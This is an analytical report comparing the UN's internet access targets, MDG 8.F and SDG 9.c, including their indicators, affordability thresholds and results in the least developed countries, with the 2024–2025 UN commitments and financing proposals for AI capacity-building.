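# The UN Internet Access Targets (MDG 8.F and SDG 9.c) as Precedents for AI Capacity Commitments

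## What the two targets promised and how they were measured

Targets 8.F and 9.c are United Nations development targets on the spread of information technology. Target 8.F belongs to the Millennium Development Goals, which grew out of a declaration that 189 states adopted in September 2000 and which ran until 2015. Governments pledged under it to make the benefits of new technologies available. Target 9.c belongs to the Sustainable Development Goals, which replaced the Millennium Goals and run until 2030. Under this target, governments aimed to provide universal, affordable internet in the world's poorest countries by 2020 but did not succeed. Both targets now serve as precedents for newer UN pledges on AI capacity, meaning the skills, computing power, data and institutions a country needs to use, adapt, build and govern AI.

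A UN development target is a political commitment, not a treaty, so no court enforces it and a state that misses it faces no penalty. It normally has a text, a deadline and one or more indicators, which are the statistics officials use to track progress. For both technology targets, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN body for telecommunications, collects the figures from governments and publishes them. Statisticians have to choose indicators that countries can actually count, so an indicator may measure much less than governments promised, as happened with both of these targets.

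### Target 8.F

Experts from the UN Secretariat, the IMF, the OECD and the World Bank turned the declaration of 2000 into a framework of 8 goals, 18 targets and 48 indicators, according to ITU's *Goals, targets and indicators*. The last target, Target 18, covered technology and came under a goal called "a global partnership for development". Governments were to "make available the benefits of new technologies, especially information and communications" and do so "in cooperation with the private sector", and the target contained nothing else. The UN revised the list in 2007, and Target 18 became Target 8.F with the same wording. The new numbering appears in the *Official list of MDGs* from the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA), dated 15 January 2008.

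Target 18 had no number and no deadline of its own, unlike the targets on poverty and child mortality. Governments said they would halve the share of people living on less than a dollar a day between 1990 and 2015, and cut deaths of children under five by two-thirds over the same period. ITU had the job of finding indicators for Target 18. *ICTs and the Millennium Development Goals*, a chapter of ITU's 2003 report on world telecommunications, called the target "the most vague" of them all, since nobody could tell which technologies governments should make available, to whom, or by when.

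The complaint about Target 18 was fair, but it also applied to the other targets under Goal 8. That goal covered what rich countries would do about trade, aid, debt and technology, and none of its seven targets had a number or a date. Most of the targets for results inside poor countries had both.

ITU had to balance the ideal statistics against those that enough countries collected. It settled on telephone subscribers, personal computers and internet users, each per 100 inhabitants, and acknowledged their weaknesses. Someone with a landline and a mobile counted as two telephone subscribers. Few countries knew how many computers they had, so ITU estimated the number from sales and import figures. Where no survey of internet users existed, ITU generally multiplied the number of internet subscribers by an assumed number of users per subscriber.

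The revised list dropped computers and split the telephones in two, which left these indicators for the rest of the target's life:

- fixed telephone lines per 100 people (8.14)
- mobile subscriptions per 100 people (8.15)
- internet users per 100 people (8.16)

The number of lines and subscriptions doesn't measure how many people have access. A region can pass 100 mobile subscriptions per 100 inhabitants while many inhabitants have no phone, because others have two. Only the count of internet users comes close to measuring the "benefits" in the text, and it leaves out what people gained from being online. In its defence, ITU correctly argued in 2003 that networks are a precondition for any benefit.

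The MDG Gap Task Force, a UN monitoring group, made a more damaging criticism in its *Matrix of Global Commitments* (2011), a table of what states had pledged and what was missing. It noted that the technology commitment had no numerical target, and that the three indicators show how far technology has spread in developing countries but "do not allow monitoring of global efforts", including whatever the private sector contributed. Mobile subscriptions can rise because handsets get cheaper or a government licenses a second operator, even if no donor or company is responding to Target 8.F. High figures therefore would not show whether anyone had kept the promise. There was also no indicator for new technologies outside telecommunications, such as those for coping with climate change.

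### Target 9.c, phrase by phrase

In September 2015 governments adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals with 169 targets. Under Goal 9, on industry, innovation and infrastructure, they agreed to "significantly increase access to information and communications technology". They also agreed to "strive to provide universal and affordable access to the Internet" in the least developed countries (LDCs) by 2020.

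SDG 9.c commits anyone to much less than it seems to. On paper, it answers every question ITU had raised in 2003 by specifying the technology (the internet), the beneficiaries (the LDCs) and the year (2020). *ICTs, LDCs and the SDGs* (Adam and Minges, 2018), a study for ITU and the UN office responsible for the LDCs, treats the explicit mention of the LDCs and the internet as key features of the target.

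**"Significantly increase."** There is no baseline and no amount. Almost any visible rise would do.

SDG 9.c's phrase "strive to provide" commits governments only to try, so a government that made an honest effort but no progress would still have kept its word. The phrase came from the Istanbul Programme of Action, the ten-year plan for the LDCs that a UN conference adopted in May 2011, which called on states to "strive to provide 100 per cent access to the Internet by 2020". A few months later, the MDG Gap Task Force reviewed the Istanbul text and recorded a "lack of quantifiable targets and concrete commitments". The criticism about targets is odd, since 100 per cent by 2020 is quantifiable, but the criticism about commitments is hard to dispute, because states had not undertaken to reach that figure.

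Adam and Minges take "universal and affordable" to mean that every citizen can reach the infrastructure at a cost within their means. The target sets no figure for either word, so they suggested mobile broadband coverage of 100% and prices below 5% of average income per head. They argued that a country meeting both levels could be said to have achieved the target. ITU later used 98% as the level for coverage. Both readings are reasonable, but no state agreed to either.

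**"In least developed countries."** The UN lists countries as least developed for low income, poor human development and economic vulnerability. At the time of Adam and Minges's study there were 47, with 979 million people, or 13% of the world's population. The grammar is ambiguous about whether the phrase also limits the first half of the target. *Half of humanity is NOT online*, from the civil-society report 2030 Spotlight, calls the wording "a bit awkward" because it seems to imply that if even the poorest countries were online by 2020, the whole world would be, although most people in poverty are citizens of G20 states. The promise covered a rich family in Luanda, because Angola was on the list, but not a poor villager in India.

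SDG 9.c set a deadline of 2020, five years after its adoption and ten years before the end date of the Sustainable Development Goals as a whole.

Target 9.c makes no particular government, company or fund responsible for providing internet access. Target 8.F at least included the private sector as a partner, which 9.c does not. The Istanbul plan had included some actions for "development partners", such as start-up finance on easy terms for LDC firms that invest in new technologies, but none of these made it into 9.c. If a country was still mostly offline in 2021, its government could blame the donors and the donors could blame the telephone companies without contradicting anything they had agreed to.

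### Coverage and use

Target 9.c has one official indicator, number 9.c.1: the "proportion of population covered by a mobile network, by technology". Coverage here means living within reach of a mobile signal. The calculation is short:

coverage (%) = people living within range of a signal ÷ total population × 100

The coverage figures count people whether or not they own a phone. ITU gets the figures from national regulators and ministries, which get them from mobile operators. It fills gaps with the largest operator's published data. ITU's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025), which gives the technical definition, describes coverage as a "minimum indicator" of access.

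The words "by technology" matter because measured coverage depends on which generation of network is counted. Second-generation (2G) networks carry calls, texts and very slow data, while 3G was the first generation with broadband. ITU at first judged progress on 2G. By the time of its slides on the target, ITU (2020) had switched to 3G, which was sensible because the target is about the internet. On its estimates for that year, the switch lowered measured coverage in the LDCs from 89% to 76%, although the wording of the target had not changed.

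Whichever generation one picks, coverage contains no information about price and none about use. Myanmar shows how far apart coverage and use can be. Adam and Minges report that mobile broadband there reached about a fifth of the population in 2014 and all of it by 2016, after two foreign-backed operators entered the market. On indicator 9.c.1 Myanmar was finished. Yet only 25% of its people used the internet in 2016. The other 75% were the country's usage gap, the share of people who have mobile broadband coverage but don't go online. (Going from 4% to 25% in four years is very fast growth. The indicator would miss that as well.)

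Such a measure was chosen mostly because the data exist: operators know where their masts are. Measuring internet use requires household surveys. ITU (2025), in the notes on method for its yearly figures, says that relatively few countries run them, mainly because of the cost, and that results can take two years or more to appear. ITU estimates the missing values with models that draw on mobile subscriptions, income per head and the affordability of service, among other things. For a country without a survey, the figure for use therefore already includes an assumption about prices, and comparing prices with use across poor countries will partly reproduce ITU's model.

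The Sustainable Development Goals include a count of internet users under another target, 17.8. In that target, governments agreed to get a technology bank for the LDCs working by 2017 and to "enhance the use of enabling technology, in particular information and communications technology". Its indicator is the proportion of individuals using the internet. *Target 17.8* (2016), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, presents this as a continuation of Target 8.F, whose indicators also included internet users. Target 9.c therefore aims for universal access without an official count of users, which belongs instead to a target that sets no level for it to reach.

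### The price of a basic plan

"Affordable" has no official indicator under Target 9.c. The usual yardstick comes from ITU's price statistics, and ITU's *The affordability of ICT services 2024* (2025) gives the method. Take the monthly price of a basic plan and divide it by average monthly income, for which ITU uses gross national income (GNI) per head:

price as a share of income (%) = monthly plan price ÷ (annual income per head ÷ 12) × 100

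The affordability threshold is the largest share of average income that a basic plan can cost and still count as affordable. Suppose average income is $960 a year, or $80 a month. A basic plan could then cost up to $1.60 a month under a 2% threshold, or up to $4 under a 5% threshold. A $3 plan takes 3.75% of average income, so it counts as affordable under the 5% threshold but not the 2% threshold.

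The 2% threshold was set by the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, not by the member states that wrote Target 9.c. The Commission is an advocacy body of industry leaders, government leaders and international agencies that ITU and UNESCO launched in 2010. It had set a threshold of 5% in 2011. According to the Web Foundation (2018), its own initiative, the Alliance for Affordable Internet (A4AI), first proposed 2% in 2016 under the slogan "1 for 2", meaning one gigabyte of mobile data for no more than 2% of average monthly income. Nigeria, Ghana and the West African regional bloc took it up. The Commission adopted the 2% threshold at Davos on 23 January 2018, the date on ITU's *UN Broadband Commission sets global broadband targets* (2018), and gave developing countries until 2025 to meet it.

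A4AI (2018) overstated its success when it announced that "the United Nations" had adopted its target. The Broadband Commission made the decision without a vote of governments, and its *2025 Targets* drop the gigabyte and specify only "entry-level broadband services". When states adopted Target 9.c, the prevailing threshold was 5%. The 2% figure came with less than three years left before 9.c's deadline, and it had a later deadline of its own. Judging 9.c by the 2% threshold therefore applies a test that its drafters didn't have.

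In Rwanda in 2016, a 500-megabyte mobile plan cost 4.4% of average income, which is affordable under a 5% threshold but more than double a 2% one. Yet Rwanda's price was the eighth-lowest of any LDC. In Bhutan, the same amount of data cost 0.8% of income. Adam and Minges calculated that to match this, Rwandan operators would have to charge 47 cents a month, or Rwandan incomes would have to more than triple, which would take over 20 years at the growth rates of the time. A high price relative to income can reflect either expensive internet or low incomes, and the two call for different remedies.

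The basic plan has also grown. ITU uses the largest operator's cheapest regular offer that includes a minimum amount of data. For mobile broadband, that minimum was 500 megabytes in 2016, 1.5 gigabytes from 2018, 2 gigabytes from 2021 and 5 gigabytes from 2025. The data a plan must include has therefore more than tripled since 2018, while the threshold has stayed at 2%.

Measuring affordability against average income understates the burden on poorer people. In the example above, someone on half the average income has $40 a month, so the "affordable" $1.60 plan takes 4% of it. In the manual for its price statistics, ITU (2025) acknowledges that a price at the threshold can still be a substantial burden for people with the lowest incomes. The calculation also excludes the price of a phone. The Broadband Commission's *2025 Broadband Advocacy Target 2* puts the median cost of the simplest internet-ready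 handset in 2021 at 19% of monthly GDP per head across low- and middle-income countries, and at 25% in sub-Saharan Africa.

The measure can also understate affordability, because many poor people never buy a monthly plan. In Zambia in 2016, the 500-megabyte plan cost $9.70, or 7.8% of average income, while small farming households spent $1.46 a month on all their communications. By the usual test, they could not afford internet access. But Adam and Minges found that MTN, one of the country's mobile operators, sold 17 bundles for less than $1.46, though the smallest provided only 5 megabytes, to be used within an hour. Still, the cost of service ranked only fourth among the reasons Zambian households gave for having no access. The main reason was that people did not know how to use the internet or saw no need for it.

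## What happened by 2015, by 2020 and since

### How Target 8.F ended

About 43% of the world's people had internet access in 2015, when the Sustainable Development Goals replaced the Millennium Development Goals, according to *Why expanding internet access is critical to achieving the global goals* (2020) by Lovett, then head of the Web Foundation. In developing countries the share was roughly a third. In the least developed countries, only 14% of people were online even a year later, according to ITU's *Connectivity in the Least Developed Countries* (2021).

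Mobile phones had spread much further. The world had more than 7 billion subscriptions in 2015, close to one per person, up from about 740 million in 2000. The LDCs reached about 70 subscriptions per 100 people by the end of 2017, according to the United Nations' *World’s Least Developed Countries on Target to Achieve Universal and Affordable Internet* (2018). Many people there still had no phone of their own. In surveys that ITU collected from 22 LDCs, an average of 61% of people owned one (67% of men and 54% of women), and in the Central African Republic only 29% did.

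Target 8.F set no number, so any increase was consistent with it, whatever gap remained, and none of this counts as missing the target. But a person in an LDC was about a third as likely to be online as the average person in the world.

In 2003 the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference in Geneva, called for more than half of the world's people to have information technology within their reach by 2015. ITU estimates that 95% of people had a 2G signal that year and 78% had 3G, so the world easily met the goal if "within reach" means living near a mast, but fell seven points short if it means being online. People could therefore still argue about the result, even though the goal had the number and date that Target 8.F lacked.

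### Two forecasts for 2020

The first forecast for Target 9.c came on 22 February 2016, five months after governments adopted the target. A4AI (2016) announced that, on current trends, the LDCs would reach universal access in 2042, and judged that internet access was unaffordable for over 70% of their people. A4AI's *The 2015-16 Affordability Report* also predicted that 16% of people in the world's poorest countries, and 53% of people worldwide, would be online in 2020, the target's deadline.

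A4AI blamed poverty and inequality. In 2014, 500 megabytes of prepaid data cost an average of 15.2% of income per head in the LDCs, about three times the 5% threshold then in use. Of the 51 developing and emerging countries that A4AI studied, 25 met that threshold for someone on the average income, but only nine met it for the poorest fifth of earners.

On 24 January 2018 the United Nations announced that the world's poorest countries were "on track to close the digital divide". It based this on projections that by 2020 mobile broadband would cover 97% of people in the LDCs and prices would be "relatively affordable". The price projection used the 5% threshold, which the Broadband Commission had replaced with 2% the day before.

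The press release gave a generous summary of the study the UN was launching, by Adam and Minges. The study's foreword claimed only that "several" LDCs were on track. Adam and Minges had sorted all 47 countries by coverage, price and secondary schooling, and placed 14 on track. Another 19 might reach at least one of the levels, and 14 were unlikely to get there by 2020. They also forecast that less than a quarter of people in the LDCs would be online by 2020, the deadline for "universal" access. The press release mentioned skills shortages but left out this forecast.

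### The result

Bangladesh and Bhutan were the only LDCs to meet the target by the deadline. ITU counted a country as meeting it if 3G networks covered at least 95% of the population and 1.5 gigabytes of mobile data cost no more than 2% of average income. One passage of the same report gives the coverage threshold as 93%, the world average. By ITU's count, four more countries met only the coverage requirement, two met only the price requirement, and 38 met neither. ITU considered 26 countries not close to meeting the target.

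Seven of the countries that missed the 2% price threshold and were not otherwise near the target would have met the old 5% threshold. But the 2018 announcement would still have been wrong under the 5% threshold, because coverage had also fallen well short.

A country could meet ITU's test for universal and affordable access while many of its people were offline. Bangladesh met the test in 2020, but in a UNICEF survey a year earlier, only 13% of women aged 15 to 49 used the internet.

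The size of the shortfall in the LDCs depends on what one counts. The table uses ITU's October 2020 estimates of coverage and its later estimates of use. The last column applies the 2020 percentages to the LDCs' total population that year, 1.06 billion.

| What one counts | Share of people in LDCs, 2015 | Share in 2020 | People left out in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living within range of 2G | 86% | 89% | about 120 million |
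| Living within range of 3G | 53% | 76% | about 250 million |
| Living within range of 4G | 15% | 41% | about 630 million |
| Using the internet | 14% (2016) | 25% | about 800 million |

Measured against ITU's 98% coverage level, the LDCs were nine percentage points short on 2G, 22 on 3G and 57 on 4G. ITU switched from 2G to 3G in the deadline year, which made the LDCs' final position look worse but their progress look better, because 3G coverage had risen by 23 points in five years and 2G coverage by only three. There is a good case that the LDCs met the first half of Target 9.c, "significantly increase access", because the number of internet users there almost doubled in four years, from 132 million in 2016 to 260 million in 2020.

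The figure for use is the least reliable in the table. In October 2020 ITU estimated that 19% of people in the LDCs were online, and the following year it said 25%, a difference of more than 60 million people. Surveys of the same country can disagree substantially, partly because some people who use social media tell interviewers that they don't use the internet.

A4AI's forecast of 16% was too low, by three points on the earlier estimate and nine on the later one. Its forecast of 53% for the world was close to ITU's estimate of 51%. Adam and Minges were almost exactly right about use, but they projected 97% coverage and the result was 76%. They had extended the coverage trend of earlier years, which worked for one year, 2017, when they projected 69% and the result was 68%. Growth then slowed to about two points a year, while their projection rose by nine or ten. The UN had announced their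 coverage forecast but left out their forecast of use.

Their price forecast is harder to judge. They expected 500 megabytes to cost less than 5% of average income by 2020, but by then ITU was pricing 1.5 gigabytes. ITU's report puts the average price of the larger plan at 6.8% of income, while ITU's summary of the report puts it at 13.9%, both above 5%.

### Why the networks stopped

Operators build first where many customers live close together and can pay. The remaining areas are thinly populated, poor or mountainous, and each new mast there serves fewer people who spend less. The near standstill in 2G coverage fits this pattern, since operators had been building those networks for decades and still left out one person in nine. ITU attributes the slowdown in mobile broadband to weak competition, a shortage of radio spectrum, too little infrastructure sharing and "perceived limited demand".

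Distance adds to the cost because a mast needs a link to a national backbone, the high-capacity network that carries data around a country. In 2020 only 28% of people in the LDCs lived within 10 kilometres of a backbone, and about 14% lived more than 100 kilometres away.

Many LDCs run universal service funds, which are meant to pay for networks and services that the market won't provide. ITU judged the funds "largely ineffective" at extending rural coverage and suggested that they pay for training instead. Uganda's fund, which takes 2% of operators' revenue, is a possible model. According to Adam and Minges, it helped to raise the share of government secondary schools with a computer laboratory from zero in 2003 to 92% in 2015.

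The two countries that passed did so in different ways. Bangladesh has 165 million people on mostly flat, crowded land, so four private operators could compete on price and still make money in the countryside. Bhutan has under a million people in the Himalayas and only two operators, one of them state-owned. Its regulator pressed both to lower prices, its universal service fund paid for remote coverage, and the government leased the national backbone to operators for free. Bhutan also has plentiful and fairly cheap hydroelectric power. Many other LDCs lack the reliable, affordable electricity people need to charge their phones.

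### Why people with a signal stayed offline

Lack of network coverage explains only the smaller part of the shortfall. In 2020, 24% of people in the LDCs had no mobile broadband signal, while another 51%, or 539 million people, had a signal but did not use the internet. This usage gap was up from 49% in 2016 because coverage grew slightly faster than use did.

In 2016, A4AI blamed cost, saying that the vast majority of people offline could not afford a basic connection. ITU came to doubt this, drawing on a survey that the research group LIRNEasia ran in eight LDCs in 2017 and 2018. The survey asked people who did not use the internet for their main reason. On average, 78% said they did not know what the internet was. Another 12% had no suitable device, and only 1% or 2% said it was too expensive. ITU concluded that the service charge was unlikely to be keeping non-users offline, and that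 it mostly affected how much data people used once they were online.

That conclusion is stronger than the survey supports. People who have never heard of the internet have no opinion about its price, and many of them might find it too expensive once they learned about it. Some may already have been online, since many people use Facebook without thinking of it as the internet. The answers do show that lower prices alone would not bring most of these people online.

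Phones are a clearer obstacle. In 23 LDCs that A4AI surveyed in 2020, a cheap smartphone cost an average of 95% of a month's income. Sierra Leone, at 636%, pulls that average up, but the median was still 61%. Phones sold for about the same price in Lesotho ($18) and Mozambique ($19), but that was 16% of a month's income in Lesotho and 51% in Mozambique.

Lack of computer skills is another obstacle, as Adam and Minges's figures for Rwanda suggest. By early 2017, 3G networks covered 92% of the population, and 32% of households could afford internet access if they were willing to spend up to 5% of their budget on it. In 2014, only 9% of households had access, close to the share of people aged 15 and over who could use a computer (8.4%).

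They also compared 32 LDCs statistically, to see what went along with higher internet use:

- ten more percentage points of 3G coverage: 0.6 points more use
- a ten-point improvement in affordability: 1.3 points more use
- ten more points of secondary school enrolment: 4.2 points more use

On these numbers, school enrolment matters seven times as much as 3G coverage. But 32 countries is a small sample, and countries with more teenagers in school also tend to be richer. The model also does poorly at explaining later growth in internet use, which rose by 11 points in the LDCs from 2016 to 2020. Over the same period, 3G coverage rose by 14 points, and Adam and Minges expected school enrolment to rise by two. Under the model, those changes together would add less than two points to internet use, and a ten-point improvement in affordability would add only 1.3 more.

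Social media probably accounts for some of the difference. Many operators offer it free or at a discount, and ITU says use grows quickly as soon as apps appear in local languages and friends and relatives join. People who come online this way may learn to do little else there. In Kiribati in 2019, half of women aged 15 to 49 used the internet, but only 24% could do at least one of nine basic tasks, such as sending a message with an attachment.

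### Since 2020

ITU (2025) estimates that 34% of people in the LDCs were online in 2025, close to ITU's 2021 projection of just under a third. The estimate is lower than the 36% that ITU had reported for 2022, according to the news site IT-Online, but use almost certainly did not fall. ITU revises its estimates when it gets new survey data, and the revisions can be large. For low-income countries, a group that overlaps heavily with the LDCs, ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) gave 23% for 2025, and ITU (2026) gives 32% for 2026. A rise of nine percentage points in a year is far faster than the earlier trend, so much of it is probably revision too.

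Between 2011 and 2022, the share of people online in the LDCs rose from 4% to 36%. The divide narrowed relative to the world average, with the LDCs' rate rising from about an eighth of that average to more than half of it, although the gap in percentage points widened from 27 to 30.

A4AI's date of 2042 is still a reasonable guess. The share of people online in the LDCs grew by about 2.2 percentage points a year from 2016 to 2025, and at that pace it would reach 100% around 2055. If it kept growing by 7.4% a year, ITU's rate for 2025, it would reach 100% around 2040. The 2040 date looks optimistic, because growth usually slows when the people still offline are the poorest and hardest to reach.

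Prices have barely moved as a share of income. In ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2023), a basic mobile plan cost almost 6% of average income in a typical LDC, and only two LDCs met the 2% threshold. ITU puts the LDC median for 2026 at 6.1%, against 1.2% for the world. The basic plan now includes much more data for about the same share of income, but someone who could not afford the smaller plan is no better off unless operators still sell one.

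Mobile networks of at least 3G now cover 97% of the world's people. 5G is much less evenly spread, reaching 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. If officials change the measure to 5G, as they earlier changed it from 2G to 3G, the poorest countries will start almost from zero.

A 2020 analysis by A4AI, which Lovett cites, estimated that connecting the remaining three billion people by 2030 would cost $428 billion over ten years, or about $143 per person. Six years into that decade, ITU counts 2 billion people still offline.

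## What the UN's AI capacity commitments took from the connectivity targets

Two UN documents from September 2024 deal with AI capacity, and both took very little from Targets 8.F and 9.c. The first is the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), which UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed in 2023, when about 2.6 billion people were still offline, to recommend how the world should govern AI. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, but they served in a personal capacity, so their recommendations did not bind any state. The second is the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a political agreement on digital technology adopted by UN member states.

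### Citations and echoes

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, names neither target in its roughly 100 pages. It mentions Goal 9, which contains Target 9.c, only as a whole. In August 2024 UN staff surveyed more than 120 experts for the Advisory Body on what AI might do for the Sustainable Development Goals. They asked about all the goals except 8, 9 and 17, partly because 8 and 9 overlapped with a separate question on economic activity. The survey therefore did not cover Target 9.c or the official count of internet users, which falls under Goal 17.

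The UN AI Advisory Body came closest to reusing the targets' mechanisms in its *Interim Report* (2023), which suggested that states could report on AI much as they report on the SDG targets. That passage was about compliance with norms rather than capacity, and the comparison does not appear in the final report. The final report has only a footnote, also unrelated to capacity, that likens a proposed policy dialogue on AI to the high-level political forum, the UN meeting at which governments review the goals.

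Some of the wording is similar. The Advisory Body proposed a network "making available expertise, compute and AI training data", and under Target 8.F governments promised to "make available the benefits of new technologies". UN drafters often use "make available", so the overlap is weak evidence of borrowing.

General appeals to the UN's development record are easier to find. The chapter on capacity says that "from the Millennium Development Goals to the SDGs" the UN has long helped people and institutions to develop their capacities. Its examples are mostly training bodies and programmes, such as the UN University, a World Health Organization academy in Lyon and a fellowship on disarmament. The chapter does not mention Target 9.c, which the LDCs had missed four years earlier.

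The Advisory Body also drew lessons from past global institutions, in fields including civil aviation, climate science, nuclear power and money laundering. It chose CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency for lessons on sharing the benefits of a technology. The choice is strange because the UN had spent 24 years trying to spread a general-purpose technology to poor countries and had yearly statistics on the results. In the Advisory Body's defence, it was looking for institutions to learn from, and neither connectivity target had created one.

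Both reports treat connectivity as something AI depends on. In 2023 the UN AI Advisory Body wrote that an "AI divide" exists within a larger digital and developmental divide, and that countries without broadband and electricity would have very little chance to develop or use AI. The final report repeats the warning and calls basic digital infrastructure "a prerequisite". When asked what holds poorer countries back, the surveyed experts gave weak technological and communications infrastructure the highest rating, 4.46 out of 5, just ahead of a lack of computing power at 4.44.

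### The network and the fund

The Advisory Body proposed an AI capacity development network to link training and research centres around the world. Countries would host the centres, ideally at least one or two in each region, and affiliate them with the UN. A government would first identify its gaps, for example with UNESCO's existing diagnostic tool. The centres would then train officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs, and run online courses and fellowships. They would also provide "sandboxes", controlled settings where developers can test a system. A research team with no computing power of its own could book time on another centre's machines. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would recruit the centres and broker access to the computers.

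The Advisory Body hoped the network would help countries build their own centres, instead of gathering hardware and talent in one place. It did not say how many people the network should train, how many countries it should reach, or by when.

The second proposal was a global fund for AI, meant to "put a floor under the AI divide". The floor is a minimum of AI capacity for countries that cannot get it any other way. The Advisory Body was careful to add that it was not guaranteeing access to advanced computing, which even the richest countries and companies struggle to obtain. An independent board would collect money and in-kind gifts from governments, companies and foundations, pass some of them on through the network, and monitor the results. The fund could pay for:

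- shared computers for training small and medium-sized models, such as ones that teach farmers in their own language
- a sandbox for adapting existing open models to local data, with modest user fees towards the running costs
- high-quality data sets on subjects where nobody has a commercial reason to make them
- research on new applications and on ways of linking computers and models

The Advisory Body put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind gifts from companies. It called the range indicative and showed no calculation. The sum is less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. The Advisory Body knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a three-month training run for a language model. The annual sum would pay for five to 14 such runs.

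The list of things the fund would buy does not include electricity or internet access. The Advisory Body only aligned itself with "calls for investing" in them. Based on A4AI's estimate, connecting everyone by 2030 would cost about $43 billion a year, more than 40 times the top of the Advisory Body's range.

The Advisory Body named three models for the fund: CERN; Gavi, which finances vaccines for poor countries; and the Global Fund, which has pooled money against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria since 2002. It had already mentioned CERN and Gavi in 2023, when it also compared shared collections of AI models to generic medicines. All three organisations have budgets, staff and a specific use for their money. Targets 8.F and 9.c came with none of these, so the health funds were the more obvious model for anyone who wanted to move money.

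### What companies have given so far

The Advisory Body found no existing global fund with the size and mandate for the job. One of the funds it examined was the Joint SDG Fund, through which donors pay for UN work on all the goals. UN bodies had received $223 million from it since 2017. Companies had given it $83,155 over the same period, none of it since the start of 2023. The fund's digital transformation stream, opened in 2023, had financed one project, worth $250,000.

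This is a bad sign for an AI fund that hopes for corporate money, though the Joint SDG Fund covers everything from hunger to gender equality and gives a technology company no particular reason to contribute. An AI fund could accept computing time, models and training, which cost a company less than they are worth to the recipient and may win the company future customers. However, the estimate of $350 million to $1 billion counts such gifts, so the fund could reach its total with little cash if companies value their donated computing time at list price.

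### From draft to Compact

The May 2024 draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) was much more specific about connectivity than the text governments adopted in September. The draft would have committed them to "agree on common targets, indicators, and metrics" for universal and affordable connectivity by 2030. The adopted text commits them only to "develop and strengthen" targets by then. Several sets of targets could satisfy that wording, and no government has to accept any of them. Even the draft would have let governments wait until 2030, when the Sustainable Development Goals end, to set the targets.

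The draft also contained figures, which negotiators took out:

| | Draft, May 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a basic plan | Less than 2% of the average income of the poorest 40% | Within reach of as much of the population as possible |
| Speed | At least 10 megabits per second for everyone | Fast enough for meaningful use |
| Digital skills | 80% of people with basic skills, 60% with intermediate or advanced skills | Basic skills for as many people as possible |

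Of everything in these documents, the price figure borrows most clearly from the connectivity effort. It applies the Broadband Commission's 2% threshold to the incomes of the poorest 40% of the population, which makes it stricter. If the average income in a country is $80 a month and the poorest 40% of people receive 20% of all income, their average is $40, and a basic plan could cost at most 80 cents, half the Commission's limit. This would have corrected the older threshold's reliance on average income and given governments their own price threshold for the first time.

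The commitments in the draft are labeled with the numbers of the goals they serve, such as "SDG 9", but do not cite Target 9.c. The Compact's wording on internet access is firmer than that of 9.c. Governments "commit" to connect everyone, where in 2015 they agreed to "strive" to do so, although the sentence containing the new commitment sets no deadline.

The adopted Compact sets no date or figure for AI capacity. Governments say they will support partnerships for training and for access to open models, data and computing power. They also say they will use existing UN and other mechanisms to spread AI applications and build skills in high-performance computing in developing countries. The Compact doesn't assign shares of this work to countries or agencies, and no statistic tracks it.

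Governments made someone responsible for only one task and set a deadline for it. They asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took account of the Advisory Body's idea of a fund, in time for the General Assembly session ending in September 2025. They did not agree to create the fund or pay into it.

### The Secretary-General's options

Guterres's answer, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2 July 2025), sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0 ("AI nascent") to tier 4 ("AI developers"). In tier 0, power and internet connections are unreliable, expertise is scarce and private investors see too little return. Each of these countries needs a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national AI strategy and a part in international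 cooperation. Guterres included energy and stable internet only as part of the computing infrastructure. He gave no quantities for any of these requirements, so nobody could yet say whether a given country had reached the minimum.

A Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Most of them would be LDCs, landlocked developing countries or small island states. If all 92 countries in those categories shared the money equally, each would get $11 million to $33 million. The fund would close once it had met its goals.

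Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. Guterres also suggested that big technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $1 billion that way, the platforms would need $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $10 trillion at the lower one.

He drew on two precedents for this idea. One is the airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. The other, from the history of connectivity, is the universal service funds, an awkward choice given ITU's poor opinion of them. Both also rely on compulsory charges, whereas the technology platforms could choose to give nothing.

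The most promising idea Guterres took from the health funds is the vaccine bond. Donor countries sign legally binding pledges to fund Gavi's programmes for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, and Gavi gets the money at once. This nearly doubled its funding in its first five years. Under a similar scheme for AI, governments that joined would be bound to pay, which they never were under 8.F or 9.c.

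The plans for measuring progress improve on those for Target 9.c in one respect, by including use. The fund would publish an annual report on changes in AI capability and usage, and on their effects on development. It could also pay out as countries reach agreed milestones, as the Global Fund does.

Much would depend on the milestones. Guterres mentioned one, a national AI strategy, in connection with debt relief. In 2024, 84% of the LDCs had no such strategy, so they could make rapid progress on this milestone at little cost. But many countries with a strategy lack a clear plan for carrying it out. A government can publish a strategy without anybody in the country using AI, just as an operator can cover a district where nobody goes online.

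The table compares the two older targets with the Compact's pledges on AI capacity and with the proposed fund, which no one has committed to yet.

| | Target 8.F (2000) | Target 9.c (2015) | AI capacity in the Compact (2024) | Proposed AI fund (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is to act | Governments, with the private sector | Nobody in particular | Governments jointly, through existing bodies | Voluntary donors, with a steering committee |
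| For whom | Not specified | LDCs, for universal access | Developing countries | Mostly LDCs, landlocked countries and small islands |
| By when | No date of its own | 2020 | No date | Two to four years for a first group |
| With what money | None | None | A request for voluntary options | $1 billion to $3 billion to start |
| Indicator | Phone lines, mobile subscriptions and internet users | Network coverage | None | Yearly report on capability and use, with no set level |

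By these measures, the Compact's AI pledges resemble Target 8.F much more than 9.c. They are weaker than 8.F on measurement, because 8.F had three indicators. The proposed fund is stronger than either target on financing, provided it receives contributions.

### After the options

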